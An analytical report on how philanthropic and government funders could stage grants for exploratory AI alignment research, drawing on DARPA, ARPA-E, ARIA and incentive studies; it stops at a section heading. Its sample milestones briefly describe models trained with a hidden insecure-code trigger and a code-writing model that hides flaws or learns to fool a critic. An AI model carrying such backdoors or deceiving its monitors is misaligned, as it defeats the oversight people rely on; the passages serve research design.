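Much of the expected new money depends on AI companies going public. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a projection by Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, that AI wealth will add about $40bn a year to American philanthropy. The projection covers all causes and assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned stock market listings. If they don't, many teams could lose their follow-on money at once, and spreading seed grants across ten directions would not reduce that risk.

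Staff time may limit follow-on grants more than money does. Coefficient Giving says staff time is its main constraint, and it expects to keep rejecting good proposals. A seed grant could produce excellent results and still get no further funding if nobody at the funder has time to read them.

### If today's methods fail

OpenAI gave its £5.6m ($7.5m) partly as a hedge. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that future breakthroughs may change the alignment problem, so funders should support work that would matter even if today's dominant methods don't scale as expected. Independent teams can pursue ideas that fit no company's plans, and their work is less likely to fail for the same reasons as the companies' work.

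This option argument works only under particular conditions. Suppose there is a 30% chance that today's methods will fail. A new direction has the usual 10% chance of being workable, but a workable one is worth $40m if today's methods fail and nothing if they succeed, so its average value is still $12m. As with uncertainty about adoption, the hedge adds nothing if the funder decides on the follow-on grant before learning whether today's methods have failed.

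If the funder learns this beforehand, the plan is worth $0.49m instead of $0.14m. If there is plenty of time, the funder could do even better by waiting to see whether today's methods fail and paying for a seed grant only if they do. That plan is worth $0.63m. Assuming that an early start would always finish in time, these figures mean the funder should pay for the seed grant now unless it is at least 78% sure that a late start would too.

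The seed grant's value also depends on whether anyone would pay for further work after today's methods fail. If a late start would be useless, the seed grant is worth making as long as the chance of follow-on money is at least 29%, half the usual threshold. That chance depends on what "fail" means. If the current way of building AI stops producing better systems, researchers will have more time, but the AI companies may lose value and their shareholders may have less to give away. If AI systems keep improving and only the alignment methods fail, there may be plenty of money but very little time.

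Open Philanthropy was more cautious than OpenAI about the most speculative proposals. In its 2025 call, it acknowledged that current approaches might all be inadequate for aligning systems far more capable than people, but it set a high bar for entirely new ones. In a footnote to the original posting, *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), it conceded that fundamental research often takes years or decades to produce usable techniques, but held that there may still be enough time. If the research does take decades, and the follow-on grant arrives only after today's methods have failed, a seed grant made now gives too small a head start to matter.

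OpenAI's grant let the Alignment Project fund more projects in its first round, but OpenAI announced no reserve for continuing the ones that succeed, which leaves that later payment to others. A reserve invested outside the AI industry would make the hedge more credible if AI progress stalls. If the danger is instead that alignment methods fail while AI keeps improving, the funder would do better to pay for more of the work now.

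## Staged funding at DARPA and similar agencies

DARPA can pay for both the small first stage of a project and the much larger later ones, so a team with good results may not have to find a new funder. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) puts DARPA's budget for outside research at $3bn a year, which roughly 100 program managers oversee. The managers come from universities, companies and other parts of government, and stay for three to five years.

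### From a question to a program

A program begins when a manager sees a military need and a technical obstacle that too few people are working on. The manager asks military officers what they lack and brings scientists together to discuss what might be possible.

If an idea looks too improbable for a full program, DARPA can fund a "seedling", its version of a seed grant, for six to nine months. DARPA describes the purpose of a seedling as moving a concept from "disbelief" to "mere doubt". A full program should then move it from "possibility" to "capability". The seedling's goal is reasonable for a small grant because, in the running example, a good result only has to raise the funder's estimate from 10% to above 17%.

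Researchers usually apply for seedling awards through an office-wide call, a broad invitation from one of DARPA's technical offices. Nuckols (2025) explains in *DARPA Contracting* that these awards often inform new programs. DARPA's microsystems office promises to complete an award within 30 days of telling a team it has won, if the team accepts preset terms.

The biology office tried to be even faster with DARPA's *Seedling Week* (2024), which offered up to six awards of at most $500,000 each. Short applications were due two weeks after the call opened. About six weeks later, invited teams would present in the morning, and DARPA planned to sign contracts with the winners that afternoon. The call discouraged applicants from competing on price because doing so might lead them to propose low-risk ideas and use junior staff. It also favored plans complete enough that the team could be expected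 to achieve its goal. This standard is odd for an idea most people disbelieve, unless the goal is only to find out whether the idea works.

To start a full program, a manager needs approval from the office director and the director of DARPA. The usual way to make the case is to answer the Heilmeier questions, named after George Heilmeier, who ran the agency from 1975 to 1977:

- What is the project trying to do, in plain language?
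- How do people do it today, and where does current practice fall short?
- What is new about the approach, and why might it succeed?
- Who would care, and what difference would success make?
- What are the risks?
- How much will it cost?
- How long will it take?
- What midterm and final exams will show whether it is working?

The answers would supply most of the figures in the standing example. The difference success would make is the $12m, the risks help determine the 10%, and the cost is the two grants. The exams provide the signal, but the list has no question about how often a bad idea would pass them or a good one would fail.

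### Teams, phases and reviews

After approval, the program manager invites proposals and chooses the teams. DARPA managers can do this without outside peer review, and they often fund several teams at once, sometimes with rival technologies. *DARPA Advances HARQ With Performer Teams, Dual Workstreams for Hybrid Quantum Systems* (Smith, 2026) describes a current program in which 19 teams from 15 organizations have 24 months to make different kinds of quantum hardware work together. Some teams are writing software, and others are building the physical links.

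Programs often have a numerical target. In 2010 ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's version of DARPA, started a program on storing electricity for the grid. To qualify, a team had to project a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour, which would have been a large improvement. Azoulay and colleagues explain that a specific target for the program gives each project benchmarks that the manager can check.

DARPA can also write later work into a contract as an option with a price agreed in advance. According to Nuckols, the agency can usually exercise such an option without the contractor's consent, whereas adding a new task requires both sides to agree. The fixed price makes this arrangement more like a share option than most research grants are.

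The importance of go/no-go reviews at DARPA has varied. Heilmeier emphasized them, as did Tony Tether, who ran the agency from 2001 to 2008 and ended projects that missed their milestones. The share of DARPA's money going to academic researchers fell by half under Tether. In the 1960s and 1990s, managers relied more on broad calls for proposals and on choosing the right people to fund. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the Internet and probably DARPA's most famous success, dates from the 1960s, so it is poor evidence that strict reviews work.

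Adding reviews doesn't always help. Suppose the funder in the standing example splits the $2m follow-on grant into two payments of $1m, with a review between them. The seed grant and the review both have a 70% hit rate and a 20% false-alarm rate, and their errors are independent. After a good result from the seed grant, the direction has a 28% chance of being workable. A bad result at the review lowers this to about 13%. But only $1m remains to be spent, so finishing is worthwhile if the chance is above about 8%. The funder should therefore continue whatever the result of the review. Promising to stop after a bad result would lower the value of the plan from $0.14m to $0.05m.

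If the review passed 90% of the projects that would succeed and 10% of those that would fail, a bad result would lower the chance of success to 4%. The funder should stop in that case, and the plan with this review would be worth about $0.23m. A late review has to be more accurate than an early one to be useful, because it can save less money.

At the end of a program, DARPA tries to pass the technology to a user or producer, such as a military service or a company, that can develop it further. If nobody wants it, the work may stop even if it met every target.

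| Step | Typical sum and length | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Seedling | Up to $0.5m in the 2024 biology call; usually six to nine months | The technical office |
| Approval of a program | Varies; often several years | The office director and DARPA's director |
| Choice of teams | Varies; several teams at once | The program manager |
| Next phase | Sometimes priced in the first contract | DARPA, relying on the program manager |
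| Handover | Paid for largely by others | The military service or company that would use the result |

### The Quantum Benchmarking Initiative

The Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, or QBI, is a current program with unusually clear stages. DARPA wants to determine whether anyone can build an industrially useful quantum computer by 2033, meaning one whose computations are worth more than the machine costs. Each stage examines a company's approach more closely and can pay it much more:

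| Stage | What DARPA examines | Limit per company | Expected length | Active companies, 8 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The concept | $1m | Six months | 2 |
| B | The research and development plan | $15m | About a year | 7 |
| C | Whether the machine can be built and will work as designed | $300m | About three years | 6 |

Under DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2026), a company in Stage A can receive $150,000 after the opening meeting, $500,000 after a design review in month four, and $350,000 for its final report in month six. In Stage B, DARPA pays up to $5m for tasks common to all the companies and up to $10m for preparing for Stage C. In any year of Stage C, DARPA's payments can't exceed half of what the company spends on developing its quantum computer, so the company also has to spend its own money.

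DARPA (2025) announced in April that nearly 20 companies would enter Stage A. TechTarget's *DARPA quantum computing benchmark test seeks 'utility scale'* counted 15 selected companies and three still in negotiations. By November, 11 companies had reached Stage B, according to DARPA's *Stage B Selection* (2025). DARPA announced on 7 October 2026 that four of them (Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ) had entered Stage C, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *DARPA adds four teams to final stage of quantum benchmarking*. They joined Microsoft and PsiQuantum, which had come through an earlier pilot program.

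The early stages are cheap compared with the last one. Eighteen companies in Stage A and eleven in Stage B could together receive at most $183m, less than the $300m limit for a single company in Stage C. The $300m is not a firm commitment. IonQ says its agreement runs through 2029, but funding beyond the initial sum depends on future appropriations and DARPA's funding decisions.

These numbers don't show how many companies failed. DARPA lists only companies with active contracts, so a company waiting for its next contract drops off the list. HPE, for example, was in the first group for Stage A and isn't on the October 2026 list, but that doesn't prove DARPA rejected it. The seven Stage B companies that haven't moved to Stage C are all still working on Stage B, so DARPA has not yet shown whether it will turn companies away at the most expensive step.

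DARPA judges each QBI approach on its merits rather than filling a fixed number of places, and says that several companies, one or none might succeed. It can also admit more companies later. *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative expands quest to separate hype from reality* (DARPA, 2026) announces that Stage A has reopened to new entrants, especially those with distinct approaches.

The companies use very different hardware, which makes them hard to compare. Joe Altepeter, the program manager, told TechTarget that each approach needs its own measures of progress and that evaluating all the approaches takes a lot of expertise. DARPA has a separate team of government evaluators to do this and is recruiting more independent testers. It now thinks it more likely than not that at least one company will succeed by 2033, although it acknowledges in its call for proposals that many scientists and engineers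 expect conventional designs to take decades.

### What ARPA-E's managers did

ARPA-E provides the best data on how such an agency uses its options. By law, its program directors must recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). They can also change a project's budget, schedule and milestones while it is running.

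*Know when to fold ‘em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) used the agency's internal data to study these decisions, which it describes as real options to abandon, contract or expand a project. The study found that staff changed projects frequently, especially their timelines, and responded more strongly to poor performance than to good.

Azoulay and colleagues, including Goldstein and Kearney, give more detail from an earlier version of the study. Budgets and timelines were more likely to grow than to shrink. The changes followed projects' quarterly ratings. Projects with good ratings were likely to get more money, and those that missed major milestones were far more likely to end early.

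A project may get an extension because it has fallen behind, not only as a reward for progress, so the data don't show that ARPA-E used the option to expand more often than the option to stop. They do show that its managers used the reviews to make decisions, which many organizations with formal reviews may not do.

It is harder to tell whether the decisions were good. Goldstein and Kearney found that projects whose budget or timeline was cut were less likely to produce short-term research outputs than other projects that ended up about the same size. This could be because managers correctly identified the weak projects, or because the cuts stopped projects from finishing papers or patents. Short-term outputs are also a doubtful measure of success for an agency looking for rare breakthroughs.

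ARPA-E takes more risk at the start than a funder that follows its reviewers' rankings. About half of the projects it chose between 2009 and 2015 had review scores too low for selection by rank alone. It also chose more projects that divided reviewers than a strict ranking would have. Goldstein and Kearney argue that active management can make this risk more acceptable, because the agency can stop funding projects that do badly. If so, the option to stop is useful partly because it lets managers fund proposals that a committee would reject.

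### How much is known about staging

None of this shows that staged programs do better than unstaged ones. The ARPA-E study compares projects within a single agency that actively manages all of them. Other studies compare ARPA-E with different funders. Goldstein's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone*, in Physics Today, reports that award winners patented at twice the rate after their awards, after accounting for other influences. But those winners also received money and expert advice and were selected differently, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of staging.

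Azoulay and colleagues think the parts of the DARPA model may work only in combination. For example, a manager who chooses controversial projects needs the power to stop them, and talented people may not take the job without that power. If the parts do depend on each other, a funder that copied only the go/no-go reviews might gain little. The benefits of staging are also harder to measure separately, because agencies tend to adopt all the parts together.

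Some evidence also supports giving researchers more freedom. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds selected scientists for long periods and lets them change direction. Azoulay and other researchers found in 2011 that these scientists published more high-impact papers than similarly qualified scientists whose government grants had predefined aims. A researcher who has to meet a milestone next quarter may not follow up an unexpected result. DARPA's defenders can reply that its managers do the exploring when they design programs and choose teams, but managers can explore only ideas that they think of or that somebody proposes to them.

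Research on DARPA itself is thin. Azoulay and colleagues knew of only one pair of academics who had been given access to its internal archives. They also knew of only one quantitative analysis of internal program data from any agency of this type, by Goldstein and Kearney. Azoulay and his three colleagues, who include Goldstein and Kearney, had all worked on the National Academies' review of ARPA-E. Much of the evidence therefore comes from a small group of people. In slides about the model, Fuchs (2019) describes large-scale causal evaluation as "elusive". Breakthroughs are too rare for anyone to measure how often an agency produces them before politicians have to decide whether to keep funding it.

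A large funder could test staging more directly by choosing a set of proposals it was willing to fund, then using a lottery to give some of them all the money at once and others a first payment followed by a review. Even this would take years to produce useful results, and the funder would need a better measure of success than publications.

### A staged bet in AI safety

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) follows a similar model. Its program directors each define an "opportunity space", a promising area that too few people are exploring. ARIA then funds work there through a large program and through smaller grants called opportunity seeds, which let it try ideas without building a program around them.

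One of these programs, described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, is a £59m effort that originally aimed to create AI systems with verifiable safety guarantees. One part, TA1, developed mathematical tools for describing a system and proving that its behavior would meet a specification. Another, TA2, was to develop the machine learning needed to use those tools.

ARIA divided TA2 into two phases. In the first, it funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals for the second. It would then give £18m to a single nonprofit. In its call for the second phase, ARIA planned for work to run from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027, with technical milestones and quarterly reports.

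ARIA canceled the second phase in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), program director David Dalrymple explained that the leading AI models had improved faster than he expected. He now thought that many of the capabilities TA2 was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway, and that he would probably have selected none of the applicants. When he told colleagues this, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop immediately, and Dalrymple and the chief executive agreed that they should.

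The agency moved the £18m to the mathematical tools. In a revised plan, ARIA said it had also changed the program's direction because international agreement on the kind of safeguards the program had envisioned had become less likely. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program from the start, later replaced Dalrymple as director, and ARIA left the existing contracts for the tools unchanged.

ARIA had a real option to stop, and used it before spending the £18m. But the information that changed its mind came from AI models built by people outside the five teams. ARIA would have learned the same thing by waiting, without paying for the first phase. The benefit came from not yet having committed the larger sum.

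ARIA's decision to stop was also not prompted by a team missing a milestone. A go/no-go review should therefore assess whether the project is still needed as well as whether it is going well. Dalrymple said it hadn't occurred to him that they could abandon the selection process so late, even though he already expected to choose nobody. A conversation caught the problem earlier than any scheduled review would have, so the authority to act between reviews mattered too.

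It is too early to say whether the decision was right. The decision relies on AI companies to supply capabilities that a nonprofit would have developed with safety as its main purpose. The new program has moved toward cybersecurity, where teams use AI to build software with machine-checked proofs of its security. They work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks what they build. ARIA reviews applications every quarter and may choose to fund none of them.

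### What carries over to alignment funding

Azoulay and colleagues set three conditions for using the ARPA model. The research should serve a clear mission with measurable goals, the technology should be at an early stage with a lot of room to improve, and something should be preventing the market from developing it unaided. Alignment research meets the last two fairly well, because many of its methods are new and AI companies have only a limited incentive to pay for safety work that mostly benefits others.

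The main difficulty is setting measurable goals. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that the model would suit the BRAIN Initiative, a US government effort to understand the human brain, because nobody can measure how well scientists understand it. Much interpretability research has the same problem. ARIA's cybersecurity work is much easier to judge, because a computer can check whether a proof is valid. But a proof that a piece of software is secure doesn't show that an AI system will pursue the goals its developers intended.

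QBI offers a partial answer, since its evaluators can judge very different approaches without a common measure. A funder could ask an alignment team to describe how its method would work on a highly capable AI system, which step is most likely to fail, and what experiment would test that step. Specialists could then look for gaps in the argument. DARPA's evaluators can check a design against well-established physics, but no comparable theory predicts how future AI systems will behave, so the specialists could reject a plan that makes no sense but couldn't confirm that a sensible one would work.

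The use of expert managers is easier to copy in principle, but such managers are scarce. DARPA's figures imply about $30m a year for each program manager. At that ratio, a funder planning to spend $1bn a year, as Coefficient Giving is, would need about 33. Each would have to know enough to challenge the researchers and be willing to give up other work for a few years.

In the standing example, a good manager could easily be worth the cost. With the weaker signal (60% hits and 30% false alarms), the plan loses $0.14m. Suppose a manager's judgment improves the signal to the stronger one (70% and 20%), which makes the plan worth $0.14m before paying the manager. A manager who costs $300,000 a year and follows ten one-year seed grants adds $30,000 to the cost of each, leaving the plan worth $0.11m. With only two grants to follow, the manager would cost $150,000 per grant, slightly more than the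 plan is worth.

A manager might not improve the signal that much. Open Philanthropy's advisers and its most enthusiastic outside reviewer disagreed sharply about MIRI's work, and letting one of them make the final decision would have made it faster but not necessarily better. The authority to stop a project is more clearly useful when the evidence is plain and the obstacle is procedure, as it was at ARIA.

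DARPA's later funding is more dependable than what most recipients of seed grants in alignment can expect, but it isn't guaranteed. Congress can change the agency's budget, and in its call for QBI proposals DARPA reserves the right to limit later payments if money is short. ARPA-E's funding has been less secure. Physics Today reported that President Trump had repeatedly proposed eliminating the agency, although Congress kept increasing its budget, which reached $425m in 2020.

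A private foundation with an endowment can do better than this, because it can set aside follow-on money without waiting for a legislature. It should also let its managers keep the money they save by stopping a project, since managers who lose unspent money at the end of the year have little reason to stop a weak project late in the year. In the 1960s, DARPA could move uncommitted money into the following year.

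## Choosing milestones for exploratory alignment grants

Before paying the seed grant for each exploratory alignment project, a funder should decide which result would justify further funding, because people who have spent a year on an idea can find something encouraging in almost any result.

### Writing a milestone

A funder and a research team can write a milestone in five steps:

1. Name the belief on which the direction depends. They list what would have to be true for the finished work to be useful and look for the claims they doubt most. "Interpretability matters" is no use here because no experiment could refute it. "Our method finds hidden behavior that ordinary testing misses" could turn out to be false.
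2. Find the cheapest observation that would change this belief. It has to change the belief enough to affect the decision, which in the standing example means passing the 17% break-even point.
3. Write down which results would lead the funder to continue and which would lead it to stop. If some results fall in between, the agreement should say what happens then, such as one repeat of the test at a stated cost.
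4. Set the review for the date when the observation should be available, whether or not this matches the funder's budget year.
5. Name an assessor who doesn't depend on the grant.

The third step also limits how long a team can keep trying variations of a failed experiment. The agreement can allow one variation. If the team finds something unexpected and better, the funder can treat it as a new proposal with its own milestone.

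Who assesses a milestone matters because the team wants the next payment, and the program officer who recommended the grant may want to be proved right. An outsider who only has to say whether an agreed result occurred has an easier job than the reviewers who disagreed about MIRI, who had to judge the quality of the whole program. If a few days of an outsider's time cost $5,000, lowering the false-alarm rate by about 0.3 percentage points would cover the fee in the standing example.

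### Activity, performance and learning

Some milestones record only activity, such as publishing a paper or releasing a dataset. A competent team can usually do these things whether or not its idea works, so the funder learns almost nothing about the research direction. These milestones can still help confirm that the team has hired people and started work.

A performance milestone sets a target, usually a score on a benchmark. The result is informative only if the score depends on whether the belief the grant is meant to test is true. Sparse autoencoders with partly random components scored nearly as well as fully trained ones, so a target based on those scores would have given a funder very little information.

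A learning milestone specifies a belief, a test of it and the result that would count against it. The team completes the milestone by running the test properly, even if the belief proves false. A funder can often turn a performance target into a learning milestone by adding a comparison. For example, "score 0.95 at detecting harmful requests" could become "detect unfamiliar kinds of harmful request more accurately than a linear probe". The probe scored 0.999 in Google DeepMind's study, so a new method that scored 0.95 would have met the original target despite doing clearly worse than the probe.

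### Which test to run first

A research direction often depends on several beliefs that must all be true. Suppose test A costs $50,000 and passes 80% of the time, test B costs $100,000 and passes 40% of the time, and the funder stops if either fails. Running B first costs $100,000 plus a 40% chance of another $50,000, or $120,000 on average. Running A first costs $50,000 plus an 80% chance of another $100,000, or $130,000 on average.

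To find the general rule, let c be the cost of a test and q its chance of failure. The average costs of the two orders are

A first: c_A + (1 − q_A) × c_B

B first: c_B + (1 − q_B) × c_A.

Subtracting one from the other shows that A should go first exactly when c_A/q_A is less than c_B/q_B. The funder should therefore start with the test that has the lowest ratio of cost to chance of failure. This ratio is the average amount the funder would spend on tests of that kind per failure found, and it is $250,000 for A and about $167,000 for B.

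The rule also works for longer lists if passing one test doesn't change the chance of passing another. Swapping two neighboring tests doesn't change the expected cost of the others, so the funder can improve any list that breaks the rule by swapping neighbors until it follows the rule. *Sequential testing problem* (2025), a review, gives the same rule and another for cases where one pass is enough. If A and B tested alternative methods and the funder needed only one that worked, the funder should start with the test that has the lowest cost divided by its chance of passing. A would then go first, at an average cost of $70,000 instead of $130,000.

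Steinhardt (2018), in *Research as a stochastic decision process*, similarly advises researchers to start their own work with the tasks that yield the most information per unit of time. In one version of the rule, a task can fail at any moment, and researchers start with the task that has the highest failure rate per unit of time.

If an easier test is cheap enough, it can be better to run it first, despite the common advice to start with the hardest part of a project. If A cost $30,000, it should go first even though it usually passes.

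Funders rarely know the chances of failure accurately. *Distributionally Robust k-of-n Sequential Testing* (2026) describes the need for precise probabilities as a significant drawback of these models, and looks for test orders that work reasonably well when each probability is known only to within a range. In the example, B should go first unless its chance of passing is above 60%. If the true figure were 70%, running B first would waste only $5,000. The order matters much more when the costs are far apart. If a $10,000 test fails half the time and a $150,000 test fails a fifth of the time, running the $10,000 test first saves $73,000 on average.

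### Three sample milestones

The grants in this table are made up, but each milestone follows the procedure above.

| Grant | Belief | Continue if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | The method finds hidden behavior that ordinary testing misses | The team identifies at least 8 of the 10 altered models in a set of 20, and at least 3 more than a team using ordinary tests | The team does no better than the team using ordinary tests |
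| Oversight experiment | A critic model helps people catch flaws that another model has hidden in code | People catch at least 10 percentage points more flaws with the critic | The gain is smaller |
| Theory | A safety guarantee still holds when the honest party has limited computing power | Two outside mathematicians accept a proof for a simple case | Someone finds a counterexample that no small change in the definitions avoids |

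For the interpretability grant, someone outside the team trains 20 copies of a model and gives 10 of them a hidden habit, such as writing insecure code whenever a certain company's name appears. The team knows how many copies have the habit but not which ones. A team that guessed would find at least 8 of the 10 only about 1% of the time. With only 10 copies, 5 of them altered, it would find at least 4 of the 5 about 10% of the time. The test could still give a false alarm, because a planted habit may be easier to find than one that arises by accident in training. The opposite error could happen if the habit is too obvious, since the ordinary tests would also find it and leave the new method no room to do better. If the result falls between the two rules, the team gets one repeat with new models.

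For the oversight experiment, suppose people review 100 flawed pieces of code with the critic's help and another 100 without it. They catch half the flaws on their own, and a useful critic would raise this to 65%. By chance, the measured gain could be well above or below the true one. The table shows how often a useful critic and a useless one would pass at different cutoffs, and what the plan would be worth at each cutoff, using the other figures from the standing example.

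| Gain required to continue | Useful critic passes | Useless critic passes | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 93% | 24% | $0.29m |
| 10 points | 77% | 8% | $0.42m |
| 15 points | 50% | 2% | $0.27m |

The 10-point cutoff is the best of the three. A funder that required 15 points would reject half of the useful critics. But these values are too optimistic because they account only for errors due to chance. A critic that helps today may fail once the model writing the code learns to fool it. A critic could also pass by making people suspicious of everything, so the experiment should include sound code and a limit on how much of it people reject.

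The theory grant is the hardest to review. Failing to find a proof within a year or two is weak evidence against an idea, since the repair to the debate protocol took five years. The result that stops funding is therefore a counterexample. If the team finds neither a proof nor a counterexample by the review date, the funder can decline the $2m follow-on grant but renew the small grant once. The most likely false positive is a correct theorem that is irrelevant to the systems developers build. The funder should ask someone who trains such systems whether the theorem is relevant, because the mathematicians who check the proof may not know.

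Suppose the team could also hold a two-day workshop where outsiders look for flaws in its definitions, and that this costs $10,000 and has a 30% chance of finding a fatal problem. Its cost divided by that chance is about $33,000, far below the ratio for A or B, so the workshop should come first.

### The pull toward safe work

The main objection to such milestones is that researchers who expect a review may choose work that is sure to pass it. In the running example, suppose the team switches to a safer project that is twice as likely to be workable but worth half as much if it succeeds. The average worth is still $1.2m, but with the stronger signal the value of the plan falls from $0.14m to $0.04m. Good results rise from 25% to 30% of grants, so the funder might think its reviews were working better.

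*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models this problem with an employer and a worker over two periods. In each period, the worker can shirk, use a familiar method or try a new one. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but if it succeeds, the worker learns that it is probably better than the familiar one. The employer sees the results but not which method the worker used.

Ordinary performance pay encourages the worker to stick with the familiar method. To encourage exploration, the employer should pay nothing for an early success and reward a late one. In some cases it should also pay for an early failure, because failure can be a sign that the worker tried the new method.

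Ederer and Manso (2011), in *Is Pay-for-Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, turned the model into a game about prospecting for gold. A familiar mountain yields 100 nuggets half the time. In one version of the game, an unexplored mountain has a 35% chance of yielding 100 nuggets every time and otherwise yields nothing. Over two periods, the familiar mountain yields 100 nuggets on average. A player who tries the unexplored mountain first, and goes back if it is empty, gets

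0.35 × 200 + 0.65 × 50 = 102.5 nuggets.

Exploring therefore produces slightly more gold. But the unexplored mountain costs the player 0.75 nuggets each time, compared with 0.25 for the familiar one. A player who keeps 10% of the gold from both periods does better on the familiar mountain, because their share of the extra gold doesn't cover the extra cost. If the player instead keeps 10% of the gold from only the second period, they do better by exploring, because failing in the first period doesn't reduce their pay.

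Thirty people played the game under each kind of contract. In the main version, 24 explored when their pay depended only on the second period, 9 explored under ordinary performance pay, and 3 explored under a fixed wage.

A second game, about running a lemonade stand, is more directly relevant to go/no-go reviews. When pay depended only on second-half profits, 80% of players ended the game in the best location. That share fell to 45% when poor first-half profits would also end the game early. Adding a severance payment for players whose game ended early raised it to about 65%.

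These results are a good reason not to stop a grant because of low early scores. They are weaker evidence against learning milestones, because the players' survival depended on profits rather than on whether they had run a useful test. A short computer game also differs from a research career in many ways.

In Manso's model, the threat of termination can discourage both shirking and exploration. It does more harm when exploring is costly for the worker compared with familiar work. A team that has already chosen an unusual alignment idea probably enjoys exploring, so the threat may affect it less than it would a typical employee. Manso also finds that exploring workers need timely feedback, which is a reason to hold regular reviews. However, he finds that a series of short contracts can't do as well as a long-term commitment when the aim is exploration. This conflicts with the option to stop,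 because the employer may have to promise to keep paying after a failure even when it would rather end the project.

Telling people they are allowed to fail doesn't always change their behavior. Manso describes a Bank of America team that tested new services in 25 branches and had a target failure rate of 30%. In the first year, only 10% of its experiments failed. The team's leader explained that the rest of the bank wouldn't accept the team if it had too many failures.

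### Howard Hughes and the NIH

In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) looked for the same effects among American life scientists. The study, discussed in the previous section, compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with scientists on government grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A standard NIH grant typically lasts three to five years, and the money stops if the agency doesn't renew it. A Howard Hughes appointment usually lasts five years, and the institute tolerates early failure. If it doesn't renew an appointment, the scientist gets two more years of funding while looking for other support.

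Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes, who still needed grants from the NIH or elsewhere. The institute didn't choose its scientists at random, so the researchers gave more weight to prize winners with similar records and compared each scientist's output before and after the appointment. They excluded 49 people without a good match, leaving 417.

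An appointment increased a scientist's papers by an estimated 39% and their papers among the most-cited 1% by 97%. It also led to 35% more flops, meaning papers that ranked lower for citations than anything the scientist had published before. The extra flops suggest that the scientists took more risks, although anyone who publishes more papers will tend to have more flops. The scientists also moved to newer topics and returned to their old ones less often, which is better evidence of risk-taking.

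The scientists also had more money, and they didn't publish more papers per dollar than those with NIH funding. The institute may have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new. Azoulay and colleagues think the terms of the funding explain most of the difference, but they doubt the program would be easy to expand, because it accepts only exceptional scientists and takes up a lot of leading reviewers' time.

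For a funder planning reviews, the timing of these results matters most. For three years after the appointments, the two groups published at about the same rate, and a gap appeared only after four or five years. The institute's first review ended 15.5% of appointments, and a scientist's recent publications made no clear difference to the outcome. The second review ended 28% of those that remained, and publications did matter. About four in ten scientists had lost their appointments by the end of the second review, so the institute tolerated early failure without funding everyone indefinitely.

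### Leaving room to fail

A funder who counted successful papers after one year would have seen no benefit from the Howard Hughes terms. But it can take much less time to find out whether a particular belief is false. The code-review experiment might take six months, and the funder has no reason to wait five years for its result. The first review should be strict about whether the team ran the test and lenient about what the team has achieved. Reviews of a researcher's whole record can come later.

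The funder can also stop a direction without abandoning the researcher. The Howard Hughes terms suggest either letting the researcher move to another idea or paying for a transition period. Suppose the funder in the standing example promises the team $50,000 if the result is bad. Bad results occur 75% of the time, so the promise costs $37,500 on average and lowers the plan's value from $0.14m to about $0.10m. This is still more than the $0.04m the plan is worth if the team switches to the safer project. If the team would otherwise choose the safer project, the promise is worthwhile as long as it has at least a 36% chance of changing the team's mind. Promising the whole $2m follow-on grant whatever the result would also reassure the team, but the plan would then lose $1m on average.

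Milestones tied to one project can also steer a researcher away from a better idea. In 1980, the NIH funded three projects by the geneticist Mario Capecchi but advised him to drop one, an attempt to alter specific genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway. Azoulay and colleagues recount that he had strong evidence within four years and later shared a Nobel Prize for the work. A strict first-year milestone on the other two projects might have stopped him. One famous success doesn't show how many similar gambles fail, but it is a reason to let a team propose a different test when it learns something new.

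### What funders' terms require

Funders of AI safety research already use milestones, though often for different purposes. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds science and technology projects, usually pays its grants in one lump sum. Under its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* call, it may pay larger, multi-year projects in tranches, each depending on the "successful completion and reporting of previous milestones". The call closes on 31 October 2026 and typically offers $30,000 to $100,000. Most grants of that size can serve as a single seed grant, and the funder's option to stop is the right to refuse the next application.

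Foresight asks for concrete milestones within one to three years but also encourages speculative, high-risk projects. Its terms leave open whether a good test with a negative result successfully completes a milestone. If it doesn't, teams have a reason to choose easy tests to get the next tranche. An earlier page, Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant*, used the looser phrase "contingent on progress", which could more easily cover a negative result.

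Foresight Institute's *Guidelines and Policies* (2025) required reports twice a year comparing progress with the milestones agreed at the time of the grant. The rules excluded general alignment research and covered areas such as computer security and interactions between several AI systems, where progress is often easier to measure. The AI Safety Fund, which leading AI companies and philanthropies support, has also chosen work that suits milestones. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says that the fund's remaining money will go to "narrowly-scoped research projects" on urgent bottlenecks. Such projects are easier to judge, but a funder that supports nothing else will miss many exploratory ideas.

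The Alignment Project uses milestones mainly to control spending. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, the institute pays teams monthly, after they have done the work, if they submit milestone-based reports. A month is rarely long enough to change anyone's mind about a research direction, so these reports will mostly describe activity. The institute schedules its wider monitoring separately for each project, which leaves room for a milestone based on what the team has learned.

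The institute also separates advice from judgment when it chooses projects. Research sponsors help applicants improve their proposals, and an independent panel then assesses the proposals. But after the award, the sponsors may take part in reviews, and the project's own team assesses the final report. An assessor from outside the project would be more independent, especially when a sponsor helped design the grant.

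Both funders could make their terms safer for exploratory work by paying teams in full for running the agreed test and reporting it honestly, even if the result is negative. They would then use the result only to decide whether to give the direction a follow-on grant.

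## Whether funders stop projects that fail

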